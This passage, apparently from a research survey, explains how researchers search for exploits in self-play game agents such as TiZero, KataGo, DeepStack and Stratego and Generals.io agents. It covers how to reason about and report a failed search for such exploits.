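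How a method measures difference matters as much as the order of training. In football, a player far from the ball can move at random without affecting the attack, but a measure based on actions would treat the result as a new strategy. Fu and colleagues therefore compare the states that policies visit and how far apart those states are. In a five-by-five grid, two routes near the diagonal score 5.7 on one such measure, while a diagonal route and one along the edge score 11.3. Some action-based measures rate the two routes near the diagonal as the more different pair.

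Their method, SIPO, combines this measure with sequential search. The table gives the average number of distinct football strategies from four policies, over three repetitions:

| Method | Three against one | Counterattack | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| RSPO | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| SIPO, main version | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

RSPO did worse than plain repetition in two of the three scenarios, so rewarding novelty can be worse than not rewarding it. Fu and colleagues tested SIPO only on single-agent and cooperative tasks and left competitive games to future work. In Go, the distance between board positions would probably be large for the same cyclic attack in two opposite corners, so the two attacks would count as very different strategies.

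### An archive of bad situations: MADRID

Quality-diversity methods keep a collection of solutions instead of one. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, divides possible solutions into cells by type and stores the best one found for each cell. It repeatedly picks a stored solution, changes it at random, evaluates the result, and stores the result if its cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri et al., 2024) tests TiZero, an agent for the full 11-against-11 version of Google Research Football that had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster. The method, MADRID, searches for starting positions in which TiZero plays worse than some existing policy, rather than training an exploiter.

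A position consists of the coordinates of the ball and 20 players, without the goalkeepers. MADRID sorts positions into 160 cells by where the ball is, and keeps a separate set of cells for each of 51 reference policies, or 8,160 cells in all. The reference policies are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and the game's three built-in bots. MADRID changes a stored position by adding random noise to the coordinates, then scores it by

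V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is 1 if the side named first scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither side scores within 128 steps. A full match lasts 3,000 steps. The score is an estimated lower bound on TiZero's regret, the amount by which the best possible policy would outperform TiZero from the same position.

In about 90 percent of the positions MADRID generated, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policy scored a goal about 70 percent of the time. From random positions, the average score was slightly below zero, because TiZero is generally the stronger player. A version that kept an archive but always drew new positions at random fell behind MADRID as the search went on, so building on earlier discoveries helped. Each run took about 8.5 days on one graphics processor.

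Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-scoring examples and described 11 weaknesses. TiZero passes to players who are clearly offside and sometimes shoots into its own goal. Its players always sprint and try to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker who walks slowly with the ball can get past three defenders. It also shoots from narrow angles instead of passing to teammates in better positions.

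These scores are not lower bounds on TiZero's exploitability in a full match, because MADRID sets the players' starting positions and an opponent may be unable to reach the same position from kick-off. Some scores are also probably too high, because MADRID averages only four repetitions per position and keeps the highest result in each cell. Suppose every attempt ended in a goal that was equally likely for either side, whichever policies were playing. The true score would be 0, but the highest of 20 estimates would average about 1.3. Replaying the stored positions would correct for this.

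MADRID's archive covers the weaknesses of one fixed agent. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) describes GAME, a method that alternates between the two sides of a contest, building an archive for one side against fixed opponents selected from the other side's solutions. The paper argues that searching only one side limits the variety of strategies found. This matters less when the goal is to test a single frozen agent.

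### Attackers that sabotage themselves

In games with shared interests, attackers may all stop cooperating. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* prevents this by requiring each attacker's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner.

Suppose a frozen agent and an attacker each choose café A or café B. Both earn 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. The attacker can also stay at home, which gives both of them −1. The frozen agent always goes to A. An unrestricted attacker stays at home, which would hurt any agent equally. The restricted attacker can't stay at home, because that is never a best response, but it can go to B, because that is the best response to a partner who prefers B. The agent then earns 0, and its developer learns that it is too predictable. An agent that chose each café half the time would average 0.5 against any attacker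 that goes to a café.

Rational Policy Gradient enforces the requirement with a third policy, the manipulator. The attacker trains mainly with the manipulator, in a separate copy of the game, and is trained only to maximise its own reward. The manipulator learns to play in ways that teach the attacker behaviour that works badly with the frozen agent. It does this by calculating how its play will change the attacker's next update, and how the updated attacker will affect the agent's reward. The attacker also plays a small share of its training games with the frozen agent, so that it has some experience with it. The requirement adds no restriction in a two-player zero-sum game, because a best response to the frozen agent already meets it.

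In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, one attack cut an agent's reward from 240 to 4.6. The agent had learned to play with both players moving around each other clockwise. The attacker had learned to go counterclockwise, which works well with a partner who does the same, but these two got in each other's way.

Even with the restriction, one attacker can miss weaknesses. In a coin-collecting game where the players could not see each other, an agent trained by self-play earned a reward of 0.98. The basic version of the method reduced this only to 0.96, so a researcher who ran only that version would have judged the agent robust. Another version, which looks for behaviour that suits a second learning agent but not the frozen self-play agent, cut the reward to 0.16.

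The method also showed that some apparent variety was false. An older technique trains pairs of policies to do well with themselves and badly with each other. In one Overcooked kitchen, its policies scored 240 with themselves and 1.25 with each other, because the cooks blocked unfamiliar partners by standing in front of the plates. With the restriction, the policies scored 240 in both cases, so this kitchen offers little real variety. The restricted version ran about three times slower than the older technique, and nobody has proved that its attackers always end up meeting the requirement.

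### Counting distinct weaknesses

The number of cells in an archive is a poor measure of the number of weaknesses, because the researcher chooses the cells. Even the 11 weaknesses described in the MADRID paper may overlap. For example, TiZero's players sprint constantly, which might explain both their trouble with slow attackers and the shots they miss while running.

KataGo provides the clearest case of different-looking attacks with a common pattern. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest exploiter and training the exploiter against the hardened KataGo. Over nine rounds, every exploiter attacked a ring of KataGo's stones, but the rings differed in size, position and contents. The exploiter from the second round left a very large group inside the ring, while the last one made a small diamond. The table includes that last exploiter and others from the same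 paper:

| Frozen agent | Exploiter started from | Exploit | Win rate (agent's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Early, non-cyclic version | Gift of two stones | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic exploiter | Ring, nearly always with the same inner shape | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic exploiter | Large, oblong ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
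| KataGo after nine rounds | Previous round's exploiter | Ring around a small group | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Early, non-cyclic version | Ring, with many stones left open to capture | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Original cyclic-adversary | Ring, after passing for several moves | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) |
| Transformer-based agent | Original cyclic-adversary | Ring on a crowded board | 78% (65,536) |

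Six of the seven exploits use rings. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who knew how to beat one exploiter from the nine rounds could almost certainly beat them all, usually by capturing the group inside the ring in time. KataGo did not generalise this way. With at least 16 visits, each hardened network usually beat the exploiters it had trained against but could still lose to a new variant. The variants are probably one weakness for the purpose of explaining KataGo's mistakes, but a developer who repairs the network by training on examples may have to treat them as several.

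To test whether exploits A and B target the same weakness, a researcher can repair the agent against A and then try B again. If B still works, the repair was too narrow to cover both. If B fails, the researcher should train its exploiter further before concluding that A and B were the same, since B may have failed only because of small changes in the agent's play. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both the gift-adversary and a cyclic exploiter to the program's training. By May, the gift-adversary's win rate had fallen from 91 percent to 0 at 512 visits, and the cyclic exploiter's from 65 to 3 percent at 4,096 visits. Because both sets of positions were added together, these results don't show whether either repair would have stopped the other attack.

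*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) improves on GAME by comparing solutions according to which opponents they do well against. It runs a tournament in which every stored solution plays the same set of opponents, then ranks the opponents for each solution by how well that solution does against them. It groups solutions with similar rankings and keeps the one with the best average result from each group. For example, if attack X wins 90, 50 and 10 percent of games against three agents and attack Y wins 80, 40 and 5 percent, their rankings are the same and they would fall into one group. An attack that wins 10, 60 and 90 percent would fall into a different group. In Pong and two chasing games, using such a tournament to help select solutions gave better and more varied results than selecting them by behaviour.

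Similar rankings can still have different causes. The gift attack and some of the cyclic attacks all work at 512 visits and weaken with more search, so a tournament among versions of KataGo that differ only in search might group them together. Small changes to the board, like those Wang and colleagues used to break KataGo's rings, could distinguish them. The same edit should affect attacks that depend on the same mistake, whereas the gift attack should depend on whether superko forbids the recapture.

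## What it shows when no exploit is found

An exploiter that keeps losing gives a lower bound of zero or less, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. The failure can still be evidence that the agent is hard to exploit. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a serious weakness if the agent had one.

Let P be the probability, judged before the search, that the agent has a large exploit, such as a plan that would let a weak player win three quarters of their games. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the search finds such an exploit if one exists. If the search fails, Bayes' rule gives

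Pr(exploit exists | search failed) = P(1 − d) / [P(1 − d) + (1 − P)]

Suppose P, the prior probability that a large exploit exists, is 0.9, which seems fair given how many strong agents have turned out to have one. If a search that detects half of all large exploits finds nothing, the probability that one exists is still 0.45/0.55, or 82 percent. If the search detects 95 percent of them, the probability falls to 0.045/0.145, or 31 percent. Getting it below 5 percent takes a detection rate of about 99.4 percent. Someone who started at 50 percent would end at 33 percent after the weaker search and 5 percent after the stronger one, so two reasonable people can draw quite different conclusions from the same failed search. For the agent with a hidden trigger, the detection rate d is practically zero, so a failed search leaves the probability almost unchanged.

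The formula assumes that the search produces no false positives, which is nearly true if the researcher confirms every apparent exploit in new games.

### Estimating the detection rate

Positive controls are the most direct way to estimate d. Suppose a researcher plants 20 weaknesses in copies of the agent, one at a time, and the exploiter finds 19. The estimate is 95 percent, but the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 75 to 99.9 percent. If the prior probability that the real agent is exploitable is 90 percent, the probability after a failed search could be anywhere from about 1 to 69 percent. Planting more weaknesses would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't solve the larger problem that people can plant only the kinds of weakness they have thought of, which may be easier to find than the ones self-play leaves behind.

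A researcher can also check what fraction of early attacks worked on agents now known to be exploitable. This fraction is probably too high, because it leaves out every agent whose weakness nobody has found yet.

Repeating the search helps less when we don't know how reliable the method is. If two searches each have a 50 percent detection rate and fail independently, two failures lower the probability that an exploit exists from 90 to 69 percent. But suppose the method is equally likely to find 95 percent of such exploits or only 5 percent. The average detection rate is still 50 percent, so the first failure lowers the probability to 82 percent, just as it does when the rate is known. The second lowers it only to 80 percent. If an exploit exists, the first failure already makes it very likely that the method is bad at finding it, so a second failure is to be expected.

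### Local best response against DeepStack

The best-known failed search for an exploit in poker targeted DeepStack, a program introduced in *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). Older programs solved a simplified version of no-limit hold'em in advance and rounded any bet outside that version to one within it. DeepStack computes a new strategy before each of its actions, starting from the actual bets and pot. It looks ahead a limited distance and uses neural networks to estimate what each possible hand is worth after that.

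Moravčík and colleagues ran local best response against DeepStack with four sets of options. The search lost 428 mbb/h when it could only fold or call, and 383 when it could also bet the pot or go all in during the last two rounds. With 56 bet sizes in those rounds, it lost 775. With the fourth set, it could bet only in the round after the first three public cards, where DeepStack relies most on its networks, and it lost 602. Giving DeepStack a slightly smaller or larger choice of bets made no clear difference.

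The paper offers two explanations for why local best response loses to DeepStack. Either finding DeepStack's weaknesses takes a search that looks further ahead, or DeepStack is much less exploitable than the older programs. If the search was too shallow, an exploiter that plans several actions ahead should start to win, and win more as its training improves. If DeepStack is hard to exploit, the winnings of stronger exploiters should level off at a small amount, and a DeepStack-style agent for a small poker game should have a low exact exploitability. Local best response would lose in either case, so we can't tell from its losses which explanation is right.

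The losses do count against a third possibility, that DeepStack has the same flaws as its predecessors. With its best settings, local best response won over 2,400 mbb/h from each of the four older programs in the comparison. It therefore usually detects flaws caused by simplifying the game, but only if a team tries several settings, since it lost to the program with full card information under two of the four settings.

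The detection rate for other kinds of flaw is unknown and may be low. The most successful setting lost 383 mbb/h (95 percent interval ±219) to DeepStack. A copy of DeepStack would break even on average, and a best response would do at least as well, so this setting fell short of a best response by at least about 383 mbb/h. A search that plays so much worse than the agent could easily miss a weakness of 100 or 200 mbb/h, several times what a professional hopes to win.

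There is also a theoretical reason to lean towards low exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues prove that the exploitability of DeepStack's method is below

k₁ · ε + k₂ / √T

where ε limits the error of the value estimates, T is the number of solver iterations, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But the proof requires the lookahead to include every legal bet. To play at human speed, DeepStack considers only two or three bet sizes plus all in, and the paper acknowledges that this voids the guarantee.

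### Defended Go agents

In Go, researchers have trained new exploiters against agents that withstood earlier attacks. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions from known attacks, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. The table compares how existing and newly trained exploiters did against defended agents. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues, and the last column counts only the training added to an older exploiter to produce the new one.

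| Defended agent | Existing exploiter's win rate (agent's visits) | New exploiter's win rate (agent's visits) | Extra training, processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) | 1,155 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) | 293 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096) | 1,005 |
| Transformer-based agent | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | 409 |

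Anyone who tested these agents only with existing exploiters would have concluded that all four were robust. Such a test is very unlikely to detect a weakness in the KataGo networks, because the developers had trained them against those same attacks.

KataGo's developer used the first defence. Initially, 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions with a ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more variants. The new exploiter in the table's first row also won 7 of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000 visits.

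Choosing the wrong exploiter can also make a version of KataGo look safer than it is. Tseng and colleagues trained one cyclic exploiter against the December 2023 network for 1,098 processor-days and another against the May 2024 network for 293. Both exploiters started from the same weights. When KataGo used 65,536 visits, the December network lost 27 percent of its games to its own exploiter and 35 percent to the one trained against the May network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the first exploiter had a needlessly long curriculum and happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

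### The exploiters that got stuck

The second defence was the nine rounds of alternating training, starting from the KataGo network that had lost to the original cyclic-adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. It usually learned quickly to win more than 95 percent of games against that exploiter, but rarely reached 100 percent.

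In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the attack seemed to fail. The exploiters won few games once KataGo used 16 or more visits, and their curricula never got past 32, 16 and 16 visits respectively. If the project had ended after round 5, the defence would have appeared to work. The exploiter had trained for 862 processor-days in that round, more than in any earlier round except the fourth.

The exploiter from round 9 showed that this conclusion would have been wrong, because it beat all nine hardened networks, including those from rounds 5, 6 and 8, even when they used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier exploiters probably got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. They can't rule out that those three networks took more training to exploit, since the win rate rose faster in round 9.

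Luck also affected when the researchers stopped. They had planned to end round 7 after 200 million training steps, but at 190 million the win rate began to climb faster, so they let the run continue to 372 million. If the climb had begun a little later, they might have stopped as planned and counted round 7 as a failure.

A large exploit existed in all nine rounds, so if the other six attacks count as successes, these rounds give a rough detection rate of two thirds per run. At that rate, a failed run would lower a prior probability of 90 percent that a large exploit exists to 75 percent. With only nine rounds, the confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 30 to 93 percent, so the probability after a failed run could be anywhere from 86 percent down to 40. The runs also weren't independent, and each began with an exploiter that already knew how to attack rings. The detection rate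 would probably be lower against an unfamiliar weakness.

Weak attacks may also have held back the defence. After the first few rounds, the researchers were unsure whether training KataGo against such weak exploiters taught it anything useful. The attacks took 5,114 processor-days in total and the defence only 282, so there was no budget for many more rounds. The defence also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. With both sides using 4,096 visits, the original network beat the final hardened one in 66 percent of games. Even without an exploiter, that result gives a lower bound of about 0.32 on the hardened network's exploitability.

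The third defence, a transformer-based agent, trained from scratch for 563 processor-days and won two of three games against Go professionals. The original cyclic-adversary rarely beat this agent, but even a few wins by such a weak player suggested that the agent was vulnerable. The exploiter that eventually won 78 percent of its games against the agent used over four times as much computation as the agent did, including the exploiter's earlier training against KataGo. The result therefore shows that the agent was exploitable, but not that it could be exploited with little computation.

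### Human play as a test

Many agents have faced far more human opponents than trained exploiters. KataGo came out in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals have trained with it and used it to analyse games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who, before they published, had exploited either of the two weaknesses that their exploiters used. Yet people can carry out the cyclic attack without a computer once they have seen it, so years of public use had not revealed a weakness that humans were able to exploit.

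The cyclic attack on KataGo probably went unnoticed because almost nobody was looking for it. People who use KataGo to improve their Go want to play good moves, and the attack begins with moves that look terrible. If few of an agent's public games were attempts to exploit it, the number of those games is a poor guide to the detection rate.

Poker professionals had a reason to look for DeepStack's weaknesses, but the feedback they got was very noisy. Moravčík and colleagues offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars for the best results over 3,000 hands, and 11 of 33 players finished. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The most successful player, Martin Sturc, lost 70 ± 119 mbb/h after AIVAT's correction for luck, although by chip count he had won 515 mbb/h. A player trying a new plan sees only the chip count, which is too noisy to show whether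 the plan worked, even after 3,000 hands.

A recent match in Stratego was a better test. Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the types of 40 pieces from the other. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called Ataraxos, which played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The researchers told Niemeijer that the agent would not adapt, so he could safely reuse anything that worked. They paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He won one game, drew four and lost 15.

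The result is good evidence that Niemeijer did not find a large exploit early in the match. If by the halfway point he had found an exploit that won half his games, he would have had only a 1.1 percent chance of winning at most one of the last ten. The result is much weaker evidence that no such exploit exists. People learn from far fewer games than neural networks do, but the cyclic-adversary needed about a million games, and Niemeijer's 20 gave him little room for strange experiments.

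Niemeijer had longer to study an agent for Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces per side. He first played 50 games against the agent's network without search, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing three. He then played 50 against the full agent, which adds search but sets up its pieces in the same way. He won 14, lost 31 and drew five, so what he had learned did not make up for the added search.

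DeepMind's DeepNash, an earlier Stratego agent, shows how much test conditions can matter. It won 42 of 50 games on a website in 2022, but Sokota and colleagues point out that most top players had left the site by then, and that its opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met. These opponents were stronger and better informed, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from players exploiting its fixed strategy.

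The longest of these tests was in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid and see only the area around their own territory. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) entered one frozen network in the public rankings for two months, as reported in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly standings. Including a few later games, it beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

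The first of those players had 256 games to learn the agent's habits, but the overall score doesn't show whether the player learned them. A player who won 67 games scattered over the series would have the same total as one who won the last 67 in a row, though only the second would have found an exploit. All the games are public, so this would be easy to check by comparing early and late results.

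In their papers' evaluations, the Stratego and Generals.io agents played people and existing bots, but no exploiter trained against the frozen agent. Both agents learned by self-play, as did KataGo, which also beat the best human players. The results against people are good evidence of how strong these agents are in ordinary play, but they barely lower the probability that an opponent trained against either agent would find a large exploit.

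### What a rising attack cost is worth

Someone deploying an agent may not need it to be unexploitable. An online game company, for example, mostly has to worry about players with limited time and computing power. If a well-funded team fails to find an exploit, a player using the same method on a home computer will probably fail too. A defence that makes attacks need ten times as much computing power would be useful even if an exploit exists.

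There is some evidence that KataGo's defences increased the computation needed to exploit it. Wang and colleagues found that each percentage point of win rate took more computation against the networks trained on cyclic positions. They consider it plausible that much more of this training could make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical. Tseng and colleagues trained an exploiter against the network from the ninth round. The exploiter started from an early, non-cyclic version and had never faced the networks from the other rounds. After 1,401 processor-days, it was winning only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Its progress had stalled, and it had not made the breakthrough against deep search that the original exploiter had.

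In the same run, however, this exploiter was winning more than 60 percent of its games against KataGo at 256 visits after only about 500 processor-days. The original exploiter had taken longer to learn to beat the undefended KataGo. The defence increased the training needed to beat KataGo when it searched a lot, but apparently not when it searched a moderate amount.

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring this kind of robustness by the least computation needed to train an exploiter that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the agent. A successful attack gives an upper limit on this amount. For a 50 percent win rate, the computation used to train the agent itself is always an upper limit, because a copy of the agent wins half its games against it. Failing to find an exploit does not establish a lower limit, since a different curriculum or starting network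 might succeed with much less computation. The exploiter trained against the May 2024 network needed only 293 processor-days beyond its earlier training, even though KataGo had by then trained on more kinds of attack.

Attackers can also avoid most of the training by reusing other people's work. They can start from a published exploiter, as most of the new exploiters in Go did, or learn its strategy themselves. A human expert reproduced several of the attacks on the defended agents. The large amount of compute needed to train an exploiter therefore protects an agent only until someone trains one and publishes the result.

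A failed attack should make us somewhat more confident that an agent is robust if the same method has beaten similar agents, for example by finding large weaknesses in nine out of ten of them. Researchers disagree mostly about whether any existing method has such a record.

### What to report

A report of a failed search should give readers what they need to estimate the detection rate themselves:

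- **The agent.** The exact weights, rules, amount of search and settings. One exploiter against the hardened KataGo opened by passing several times. As Black, its attack worked only because a setting stopped KataGo from passing in reply and winning at once.
- **The attempts.** Every training run, including abandoned ones, with its method, starting weights, curriculum, access to the agent and computation. The computation should include what went into any older exploiter it started from.
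- **Why each run stopped.** A run that ended because the money ran out is weaker evidence than one that had stopped improving, and the learning curves let readers judge for themselves.
- **The results.** The highest win rate in fresh games, with both ends of its confidence interval, for each seat and several amounts of search.
- **The controls.** How many planted or previously known weaknesses the same method found, how large they were, and which ones it missed.
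- **Human opponents.** What they knew about the agent, what they stood to gain, how many games each played, and the results in order.

The conclusion should cover only what the search tested. A hypothetical report might read: "Ten exploiters, each trained for 500 processor-days, won at most 12 percent of 1,000 fresh games against the agent at 512 visits. The same procedure found 16 of 20 planted weaknesses." Suppose a reader was 90 percent sure that the agent had an exploitable weakness. If they consider the planted weaknesses typical, they can set d, the chance that the search finds a weakness if one exists, to 0.8 and lower their estimate to 64 percent. A reader who thinks real weaknesses are harder to find can use a lower value of d.

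The developers should also keep the agent working and let others attack it. The stuck exploiters in Go were discovered because the ninth-round exploiter could still play the older networks. When Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between Ataraxos and DeepNash, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.
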